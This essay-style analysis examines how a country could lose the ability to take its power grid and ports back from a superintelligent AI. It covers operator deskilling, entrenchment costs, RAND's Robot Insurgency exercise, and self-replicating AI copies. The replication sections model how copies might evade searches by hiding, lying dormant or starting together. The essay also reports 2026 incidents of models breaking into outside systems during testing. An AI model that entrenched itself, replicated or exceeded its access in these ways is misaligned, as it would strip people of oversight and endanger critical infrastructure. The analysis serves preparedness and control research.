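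If grid operators lose their skills in the same order, an easy drill won't reveal the loss. Recruits could follow a checklist to throw switches for years after the reserve had lost the ability to work out why a power line had failed.

### People who never learn the job

New operators may never acquire the skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, the kind of skill an operator needs when something goes wrong.

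Learners may also become less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes large experiments with arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to an AI after 10–15 minutes of use did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

How people use the AI seems to affect how much skill they lose. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. But their later skill was more closely linked to how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked. In another experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some participants received feedback meant to make them think about what they were handing over to the AI. Their unaided performance afterwards was close to, but no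 better than, that of people who had worked without AI.

Results from such short tasks suggest that recruits should try to solve a problem before the AI shows them the answer. Where the AI runs the grid every day, they can do this only in training and drills. The results can't show how quickly a control-room engineer loses her judgement.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

When a Finnish company replaced its accountants' specialised software with a general accounting system in 2015, it found that they had lost some of their knowledge. For more than ten years, the old program had calculated depreciation on the company's equipment and other fixed assets and filled in the complicated tax forms. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with the people who had to cope with the change.

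The accountants could not list the functions the new system needed because they didn't know everything the old one did. The company left out one function that somebody had called a luxury. Many months later the balance sheets no longer matched, and the accountants discovered that this function was a required step that nobody had been carrying out. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another, who had started after the old system arrived, had never learned.

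Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, so the case shows how such a loss can happen but not how common it is. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account, describes a loop in which people who rely on a program become complacent, pay less attention to the work and lose the skill to check it. Workers and managers can both fail to notice this. A program that often failed would keep its users in practice, so reliable automation may be more dangerous for a country that wants to remain able to do without it.

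Even weapons makers have lost know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends on judgement that designers pass on in person, and that a long enough break in the work could in a sense uninvent the bomb. Britain took longer than the United States to build its first bomb, even though it had sent scientists to the wartime American project.

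The United States lost the ability to make a classified warhead material code-named *Fogbank*. A plant in Tennessee stopped producing it in about 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year. According to the Los Alamos laboratory, engineers recreated the old process but got faulty material until they discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known this, so even a complete record of what they knew would not have included it.

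### What made recovery possible

Americans relearned how to make Fogbank, and the Finnish accountants learned to do their calculations by hand. The fastest well-known recovery took place in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distribution companies and opened their circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. American investigators noted that the companies were still running with limited automation long afterwards.

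Ukraine still had breakers that people could operate by hand, and enough staff who knew how. The hackers had attacked local distribution, so the national network stayed live and staff only had to reconnect customers to it, not restart the whole system. They also did not face a superintelligence trying to keep control of the substations.

The accountants had more time and help. They studied the tax rules, copied the old program's forms into spreadsheets and compared their results with its historical records. They also wrote manuals for one another, took courses and, for the hardest cases, paid consultants from the company that had made the program. In the grid example, the AI might be the only expert left to consult.

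Los Alamos and its partners could spend years on Fogbank because the existing warheads stayed in service. In all three recoveries, people could manage without what they had lost for longer than it took to recover it. The country with the AI-run grid has six days of emergency fuel, which is enough time to survive an outage like Ukraine's but not to relearn how to run a grid.

### Gradual disempowerment, and whether people would resist

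A whole society could lose its fallback capability in the same way as the reserve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could end in existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile AI. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. An efficient government run largely by AI might not need to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to correct, since people with less economic power also have less say over the laws that might restore it.

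The argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured such a decline from start to finish. If the argument is right, a state might still exist when an AI broke their agreement, but the people could no longer get the state to respond.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which he thinks is implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expecting very powerful AI could therefore set off a major social conflict before the AI exists.

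Such resistance would require people to be concerned, and there are signs that some are. In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that relying on AI would make them lose their skills. But the accountants had hardly noticed what they were forgetting, and when their company took the automation away, they objected because it had spared them tedious work. Jedlička counts lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces that will shape events.

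His objection makes an unopposed slide less likely, but it doesn't show that opposition would come early enough. After ten years without new operators, voters could elect a government determined to take back the grid when only 394 people still knew how to run it.

### When a loss in one place need not spread

Disempowerment may also be partial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI. To have control, people need to be able to change their goals, sense what is happening, decide, and act. They also need enough means to deal with obstacles, and they need to keep their efforts from working against one another.

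Chin and colleagues add that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A town that can't run its own power station may still be able to feed its people and elect its council. Recovery may then be possible if the higher levels can absorb the failure and still have the means to rebuild what was lost. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for preparing individuals, companies, infrastructure and every level of government to withstand failures involving AI. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and have little slack.

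Resilience to a grid failure mainly gives people more time to restore operators' skills or train new operators. If hospitals and waterworks stored fuel for 30 days instead of 6, reserve operators who were out of practice would have time to recover their skills, but a country with too few operators would still need at least a year to train more. Dividing the grid into regions that can run separately would help more. The remaining operators could then keep some regions supplied and teach recruits there, while other regions received emergency supplies.

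The levels also have to be independent of one another. If the same AI runs the grid, the ports and the council's offices, a dispute with it could disable them all at once.

### What drills can measure

The government can find out whether people are able to run the grid even if it can't tell what the AI is thinking. It can count its qualified operators and record their ages, and the count would have shown the 15% annual decline in the first year. It can also test how long a restart takes, whether staff can diagnose unexpected faults, and how long the hospitals' fuel actually lasts. If a restart took 3 days in one test and 4 days two years later, the same trend would bring it to the six-day limit in another four years.

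The drills in the agreement can't show whether the reserve could restart the grid by hand, because they begin with a working grid and last 48 hours, while a restart takes three days even when the reserve is in good practice. Nobody would black out the whole country for a test, but the government could disconnect one region at a time, after moving vulnerable patients and bringing in spare generators. It could choose the faults without telling the operators. It would also need to vary the staff, since a few veterans could otherwise get a crew of recruits through every test, hiding the recruits' lack of skill until the veterans retired.

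Counting passes and failures yields little information. With four drills a year, a reserve that has only an 86% chance of passing each one would still pass all 20 drills in five years about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate below 98% with 95% confidence, the country would need about 149 passes in a row. That would take 37 years, and most of the original operators would have left by then. Restart times and unsolved faults show a decline much sooner.

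A drill also has to exclude the AI completely. Even a well-meaning AI might spoil a drill by steadying the grid to prevent a blackout. Whatever the AI's motive, the remedy is a physical separation that it cannot override, and whether that separation holds depends on who commands the equipment.

Even then, the operators face only the faults the organisers have thought of, while in a real confrontation the AI could create new ones. A failed drill is therefore more conclusive than a successful one. If the reserve can't restart one region unopposed, the country can't rely on it to restart the whole grid against a superintelligence. A successful drill shows that people still know how to run a grid, but not that they could do so if the AI tried to stop them.

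## Infrastructure that cannot be taken back

A well-practised reserve is no use if the government never sends it in. Taking the grid back from the AI would disrupt hospitals, ports and factories for days, so ministers may decide to tolerate a minor breach. The AI would then keep the grid without having to resist anybody.

A port that uses an AI to schedule its cranes can go back to its own schedulers and lose a little speed. A port that depends on the AI can still remove it, but ships may queue for weeks. If the AI holds the only working controls for the cranes and the port cannot install others, removing the AI would cause more disruption than the port is willing to accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

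### When the threat to withdraw stops being believable

*Entrenchment* is a state in which taking a system back from the AI would cost humans more than tolerating the breach. If W is the cost of withdrawing the system and B is the cost of tolerating the breach, humans will withdraw it only if

W < B

The table gives assumed values of W for the country with the AI-run grid, in billions of dollars.

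| What humans take back | Cost at signing | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | 2 | 30 |
| The ports | 1 | 10 |
| Both together | 3 | 60 |

After ten years, the government has to be ready to take over both the grid and the ports. Taking back only the grid looks cheaper, but the AI could respond by stopping the ports.

Suppose a breach would cost the country $5 billion. At signing, the government could take the infrastructure back for $3 billion and would rather do that than accept the loss, so an AI that expects this has a reason to comply. Ten years later, taking it back would cost $60 billion, and the government would rather lose the $5 billion. The AI can work this out, so it no longer believes the threat, and it can take anything worth less than $60 billion to the country without a response. If the attempt to take the infrastructure back had only a 50% chance of working,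 that limit would rise to $120 billion, because the government would pay the full cost for half the expected benefit.

A series of small breaches can do more damage than one large one. If the AI commits a $5 billion breach every year, the country loses $65 billion in thirteen years, even though no single breach justified spending $60 billion to take back the grid. Taking back the grid will not recover those losses, so past breaches matter mainly as evidence of future ones. A government that expects twenty more should act at once, since they would cost $100 billion in total, but it will wait if it looks only as far as an election in four years and counts only $20 billion in losses.

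A law that made withdrawal automatic would help only if the AI believed nobody would repeal it during a blackout. Making the response cheaper is more reliable. If humans could take back a single region and its two data centres for $2 billion, it would again be worth responding to a $5 billion breach. W is therefore the cost of the cheapest response that would restore the terms, which may be much less than the cost of removing the AI altogether.

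### What raises the cost

Taking back both systems costs $20 billion more than the two separate costs combined because each needs the other to restart. The ports' cranes need electricity, and the power stations burn fuel that arrives by ship. Suppose the ports need 7 days of power before they can unload fuel again, and the power stations hold a 5-day supply. Either system could restart if the other were working. When both stop, the stations run out of fuel two days before the first delivery unless they ration their output to about 70% of normal. A larger fuel store would solve the problem, but somebody has to notice it first, and the AI may be the only party that has studied both systems together.

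Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it passes between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks, can take years to replace. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report from the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait at two to four years, compared with months in 2020. Power Magazine cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 that found an average wait of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. According to Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026), buyers now wait up to four years for some high-capacity units, and one engineering consultant doubts that new factories will close the supply gap within five years. Spares seldom fit because most large transformers are custom-built. ARPA-E (2026),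 the US energy department's research agency, estimates that manufacturers build only about 1.3 to each design, and the heaviest weigh some 400 tons.

An AI that resists removal might damage transformers, although removing it would not in itself do so. MeriTalk's *GAO Prods DoE to Action on Cyber Risky Grid Transformers* reports that American government auditors have warned that cyberattacks can damage transformers, and that officials estimate replacing them could take years. An AI that runs the grid already has the access that a hacker would need to steal. An ordinary customer's wait of 128 weeks for a transformer is about 150 times as long as the country's six days of hospital fuel would last. In an emergency, however, a government could divert transformers from other projects or repair old ones, so the blackout might be much shorter than that wait.

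Control software usually obeys whoever holds the right credentials. If the AI issues the passwords and cryptographic keys, engineers can access a substation only as long as the AI lets them. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, from its *permissions*, the actions it is authorized to take. They note that an AI with access to credential management could expand its own privileges. They recommend giving an AI only the access its task requires, and planning for the possibility that it will persuade people to grant more. Limits on an AI's permissions restrain it only if something outside its control enforces them.

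*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that treats control as a loop, in which a controller acts on a process through actuators and learns the result through sensors. Applied to the grid, this means skilled operators need switches that respond to them, meters that show the true state of the network, and a way to talk to one another. If the telephones and data links run through systems the AI manages, the order to take over the grid may never reach the substations, or a false order may arrive first.

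*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, and that is right about the AI itself, which runs in 20 registered data centres. But if the grid's control software runs in the same buildings, cutting their power also switches off the grid's controls. Separate controls for the reserve would avoid this and would be far cheaper to install before signing than ten years later.

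### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how American officials and analysts reacted to a simulated crisis of this kind. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025 with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

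In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

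Attribution mattered because the best response depended on who had launched the attack. If China had launched it, participants regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If AI agents had launched it, participants wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

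All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how a shutdown would affect the people who relied on them. Some wanted shutdown switches physically built into the machines, since an AI might disable a software switch. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, which the government would need to coordinate any response. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

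In every run, some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. In the grid example, if the AI caused a blackout and the government blamed foreign hackers, the government might therefore give the AI more control over the grid to defend it, which would make the grid harder to take back.

The exercise is evidence about what experienced people look for in a crisis and find missing. It can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether any response would work, because the researchers decided in advance that the agents had already spread around the world. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, so they put most of their hope in preparation.

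### Enough access to cause a disaster

Stix and colleagues call a society's position before such an attack a *state of vulnerability*. In this state, an AI has, or could obtain by itself, enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", their term for a fault in an AI whose goals are exactly what its developers intended.

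Humans can create this state by giving an AI access to critical systems, perhaps because it is profitable or their competitors are doing it. An AI can also create it by taking access that nobody meant to give. The country in the grid example is probably vulnerable from the day of signing, when it puts the grid, the ports and the chip plants in the AI's hands. This doesn't break the agreement, which limits chips and copies but not access.

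Stix and colleagues argue that a society in this state will very probably lose control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. How much this should worry a government depends on how soon that is likely to happen. With a constant 1% chance of a triggering fault each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the fifty-year figure is about 5%. Nobody has measured the rate, and it may change whenever the AI gains new abilities or access. Humans might also contain some failures. Stix and colleagues accept that good safeguards could, at least in theory, hold off the disaster indefinitely, though people might never know whether the safeguards or luck had kept them safe.

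A country can be vulnerable to an AI that is not entrenched. The AI might be able to black out the country even though the reserve could easily take over the grid. But vulnerability makes entrenchment easier, because an AI that can wreck transformers can make withdrawal riskier by making it clear that it would wreck them in response.

### The East India Company's troops

Human governments have accepted arrangements with a similar effect. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, made treaties called *subsidiary alliances* with Indian rulers. The Company stationed troops in a ruler's territory and promised to defend him. The ruler paid for the troops in money or land, usually reduced or dismissed his own forces, and gave up the right to negotiate independently with other powers.

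The Nizam of Hyderabad took six East India Company battalions in 1798 and agreed to disband his own corps of about 14,000 soldiers under French officers. Two years later he gave up territory to pay for a larger Company force.

Events in Awadh, in northern India, are closer to a breach. The Company put Saadat Ali Khan on the throne in 1798, and he agreed to pay it 7.6 million rupees a year for troops. Under their treaty, he was to keep full authority over his household, lands, troops and subjects. Soon afterwards the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, pressed him to disband most of his army and accept more Company soldiers. Saadat Ali objected that this violated the treaty, but the Company had the strongest army in his country. In 1801 he gave up about half his territory. The Company annexed the rest in 1856.

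The payments weakened the rulers. C. A. Bayly's *Indian Society and the Making of the British Empire* (1988) describes how the cost of the troops strained their finances and contributed to crises that drew the Company further into their affairs. Michael Fisher's *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) traces how the Residents, the agents the Company posted to Indian courts, gained increasing control over rulers' contacts with one another, which made a joint response harder to organise. The Peshwa Baji Rao II accepted an alliance with the Company in 1802 after a rival drove him from his capital. He went to war with the Company in 1817 and lost his state within a year.

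These cases show that a party can give up its means of enforcement under terms it has accepted, and that a written guarantee then gives it little protection. The parallel with the grid example is limited, though. Many rulers signed under threat or after a defeat, whereas the country in that example can still run its own grid when it signs. The Company also depended on Indian revenue and on Indian soldiers, who could change sides, as thousands did in the rebellion of 1857, many of them from Awadh. An AI whose copies share its goals may not have this weakness.

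Not every alliance ended in annexation. Hyderabad kept its own ruler until 1948. The British took over Mysore's government in 1831 and returned it to the ruling family in 1881, but the family had no way to compel them to do so.

### A slope with cliffs

For any one breach, entrenchment has an exact threshold, where W equals B. But breaches vary in size, so entrenchment across all of them is gradual. As the cost of withdrawal climbs from $3 billion to $60 billion, withdrawal stops being a worthwhile response to larger and larger breaches. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, calls this process *path dependence*. Once a society has built its infrastructure and supply chains around a technology, its past choices make some later ones much more expensive.

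Even when taking back infrastructure would be very disruptive, a country may still do it in response to an extreme breach. People who would not accept a $60 billion disruption over a breach involving some extra chips might accept it to prevent a massacre. If so, they have not yet passed the point of no return. An AI that understands this will avoid any breach large enough to provoke that response.

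The harm from delays in taking back a power grid can rise steadily and then jump when a physical limit is reached. Suppose each day without power costs the country $4 billion, and people need five days to take back the grid. If they need six, the country loses another $4 billion. If they need seven, emergency fuel runs out, hospitals and water pumps stop, and patients start to die. Earlier one-day delays had cost only money, so the yearly accounts would give little warning. The country could also reach this point overnight through a single event, such as the loss of the reserve operators' credentials or of a few transformers that nobody can quickly replace.

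Stix and colleagues say that nobody knows when a society will cross the threshold into vulnerability. But a government can find some points of no return by timing its drills, and it can move them. Four more days of fuel would make the seven-day takeover survivable again, but the country would still be entrenched, because it would be better off tolerating any breach that harmed it less than the blackout would.

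## Copies that sustain themselves

Extra fuel and well-trained operators help a country switch off an AI at sites the country knows about. The agreement in the grid example also bans copies outside the 20 registered data centres, and cutting power to those centres would not stop a copy running elsewhere. If such copies replaced themselves faster than humans could find them, the country could not enforce the ban again, even if people ran the whole grid by hand.

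### Copying, running and lasting

A model's weights are a file, which is easy to copy. A stored copy is already a breach, but it does nothing until a person or another AI loads it onto a machine with enough memory. A running copy needs electricity and computing time, which it has to buy or steal. It stops when a bill goes unpaid, the machine's owner notices it, or a defender deletes it. A population of copies lasts only if its members obtain enough computing time and money to replace the ones that stop.

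RepliBench, a 2025 test of AI systems by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the problem similarly, with separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers and staying there for long periods. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count a new system as a member of such a population only when it is active and can help to add others, so neither copying the weights nor renting a machine adds a member by itself. An AI that directs several subordinate programs counts as one member.

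*Self-sustaining replication* is copying in which new copies appear at least as fast as humans can remove them. Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease with a *reproduction number*, R. Here, R is the average number of new copies that a copy makes before humans remove it.

### A threshold at one

Suppose a running copy lasts 10 days on average and makes a new copy every 12.5 days. Each copy then makes an average of 10 / 12.5 = 0.8 new copies, so R is 0.8. Those 0.8 copies make 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, counting the original. If 50 copies escaped, there would be about 250 in total over time, and about a 99% chance that none would be left after a year.

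If each copy instead makes a new one every 8 days, R is 1.25 and the population doubles about every four weeks on average. It may still die out, because humans might happen to remove the early copies before they have any successors. Let q be the probability that the whole line from one copy dies out. With these rates, the chance that humans remove the copy before it makes a successor is 4/9. Otherwise, with probability 5/9, there are two copies, and both their lines have to die out. So

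q = 4/9 + 5/9 × q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one is correct when R is above 1. In general, q is 1/R. At R = 1.25, the line from a single escaped copy therefore dies out four times out of five. With 50 copies, the probability that all 50 lines die out is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

The number of copies at the start matters a great deal when it is small. If humans cannot get R below 1.25, the chance of getting rid of every copy is 51% with three copies at large and 41% with four. A country that wants at least an even chance therefore passes its point of no return at the fourth copy, and a country that insists on 90% passes it at the first.

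### How hard humans are willing to look

R depends on the defenders as much as on the AI, because a copy leaves fewer successors if humans find it sooner. All the figures in the table are assumed, including the rate of one new copy every 4 days from each existing copy.

| Removal effort | How long a copy lasts | R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer security | 10 days | 2.5 |
| A national search | 5 days | 1.25 |
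| A joint search by every country with large data centres | 3 days | 0.75 |

The breach is irreversible only if R stays above 1 under the greatest removal effort that humans can carry out and bear. The R of 2.5 measured under ordinary security therefore doesn't show that it is too late. In this example, humans can still remove the copies if the other countries join in.

The joint search also has to continue for long enough. At R = 0.75, it takes about 12 weeks to reduce 1,000 copies to an average of one. If the search became too expensive and stopped after six weeks, about 30 copies would be left. Once security returned to its ordinary level, those 30 would grow back to 1,000 in just over three weeks. A government that can afford only six weeks should therefore plan as if it had no joint search, unless it can shorten the search by finding the copies while there are still few of them.

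### Copies that cooperate, hide or wait

The calculation assumes that each copy acts independently and that the rates of copying and removal stay constant, which is more realistic for a disease than for an AI that plans.

Crawley and Tanaka, who work at Harvard and NTT Research, drop the assumption of independence. In their model, the members of a population work together on breaking into new computers, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. The chance of success for N members is

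p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the chance for a group of a tested size N₀, and β says how much the group gains from growing. In their main example, 16 members succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses. R is therefore 0.5, and the population shrinks. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Yet after not quite five doublings, at about 463 members, success reaches 20% and R reaches 1. Any larger population grows, although no single member has become more capable.

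Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. Some species decline whenever their numbers fall below a critical level. In 1932, Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The figure of 463 is too uncertain to use as a forecast. If β were twice as large, the critical size would be about 86, and if it were half as large, about 13,400. The model also assumes that one successful break-in lets every member add new ones, that computers never run short, and that a bigger population is no easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and don't claim that any present population is near such a threshold. Their warning about testing still applies despite these uncertainties, because it requires only that cooperation help. They note that OpenAI has put about 10,000 agents to work at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results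 on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

A critical size could also help the defenders. If they reduce the population below it once, the remaining copies should die out under ordinary security, whereas with independent copies they have to keep R below 1 until none are left.

An adversary that plans can also exploit averages, because an average R below 1 can hide a group of copies that is growing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies are on well-guarded machines, where a copy lasts 5 days and makes a new one every 10, so R is 0.5. The other 100 are in obscure places where R is 1.25, as in the earlier example, and copies in each group make new ones in the same kind of place. The average R is 0.575, which looks safe. After a month, only about 260 copies are left and the search seems to be working. But most of those are the hard-to-find ones, and after four months there are about 2,000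 copies.

The AI could also leave some copies stored and switched off until the search is over. Or it could prepare places for 50 copies and start them all at once. Humans would then lose their best chance, the early period when a line that starts from a single copy usually fails.

Identical copies of an AI can be easier to remove than is commonly assumed, because they share their weaknesses, and a single discovery might let humans remove nearly all of them in a day. An AI that foresaw this would make its copies differ, but each change would add some risk that they stopped sharing its goals.

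### What present systems can do

The longest series of measurements comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two did best at obtaining money and computing power, in tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time from a cloud provider. They had more trouble setting themselves up on the new computers and keeping access to them.

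The Institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the test tasks are simpler than the real ones. An AI with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would have only about a 13% chance of completing all four in one attempt, though it could try again if its failures went unnoticed. The Institute had also seen no model try to replicate without being prompted.

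According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that can't do RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. RepliBench was therefore useful for ruling out self-replication while scores were low, and becomes less useful as they rise.

Reviews of the older evidence have been cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that a real loss of control would require an AI to combine several abilities over a long period, which systems at the time could not do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with a study that tested fewer but more complete scenarios. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to replicate and the other study as weak evidence for it. No model in either study kept replicating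 without human help against realistic obstacles.

Newer experiments combine more of the steps. Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models broke into other machines in tests and copied themselves there. They point out that people might also release such agents on purpose. In the grid example, an unregistered copy might therefore be a criminal's work rather than a breach by the AI, and the country would need to find out which before cutting anyone's power.

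On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could spread through cheap household devices instead of data centres. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete them all. A much larger model, GLM-5.2, completed them in a simplified version of the test with some of the security removed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

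But GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model on each device, not copying itself. It was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, the small models would not count as members of the population, because they could not have added others. Switching off the one server would have ended the spread. Anthropic projected that small models might manage the whole process alone by the end of 2026 if the past trend continued. It expects such populations to spread slowly.

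None of these experiments measures R. They record how often an AI succeeds in making a copy, but R also depends on how long the copy would last with people looking for it, and the experiments provide little evidence about that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the running services to show what agents do under threat of removal. Estimating R would also require human defenders with the tools and budget they would really have.

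### The unauthorised actions of summer 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing, as Common Dreams reported. Both companies were testing the models without the extra safeguards they put on public versions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, and that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

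These incidents bear on some of the doubts about laboratory tests. The targets were real, and OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and coordinated their actions, the kind of cooperation Crawley and Tanaka's model depends on. But breaking into a computer falls far short of sustaining a copy on it, and in October Crawley and Tanaka still treated the takeoff of an AI population as something nobody had observed. The behavior of a model that believes it is in an exercise also reveals little about whether a superintelligence would break an agreement. The incidents do undermine the assumption that a developer always knows where its agents are acting.

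### Removal on a global scale

If copies had already spread around the world, humans might consider measures far more drastic than a search. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent threat to humanity and left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

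The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail, since a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to deal with any surviving copies.

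Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to do. Vermeer considers three ways:

- Governments could make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and it would need to control nearly all of them at once.
- They could shut down the root of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the twelve sets of root servers. However, stored records would keep most lookups working for up to a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
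- They could disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges, along with key groups of cables, might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. Humans would still have to remove every copy, and coordinate the work without the internet. Losing the internet could cancel much of the shutdown's benefit. In the earlier example, the joint search keeps R at 0.75 because it finds each copy within 3 days. Suppose a shutdown slows copying from once every 4 days to once every 12, but the search teams lose contact with one another and a copy again lasts 10 days. R then rises to 0.83, and the population takes about six weeks to halve, compared with just over eight days under the joint search. Before using a shutdown,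 a country should therefore give its search teams their own means of communication.

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Humans would have an advantage because they could run the hunters in whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could break into. But a hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI in order to win, and humans could lose control of it too. In the grid example, the AI best able to hunt the copies may be the one that made them.

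Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that people should concentrate on preventing such a spread and planning together in advance. His paper is a preliminary analysis that does not test any of the options or estimate R. It also does not show that R would stay above 1 under the greatest effort humans could make, since countries acting together with a prepared plan could do much that one country could not do alone on short notice. It does give a reason to doubt that an emergency measure would make up for a failure to prepare.

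### Scarce chips and power

The best reason for optimism is that a superintelligence would probably need far more hardware than an ordinary computer virus. Few machines could run it, most of them are in data centres, and they use enough electricity to attract attention. The machines also wear out, and the AI would depend on human industry for replacements unless it had its own factories.

The AI model GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, Tom's Hardware reports, and even a small model ran slowly when Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes to run it. The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. An AI running that slowly would have trouble evading the people looking for it.

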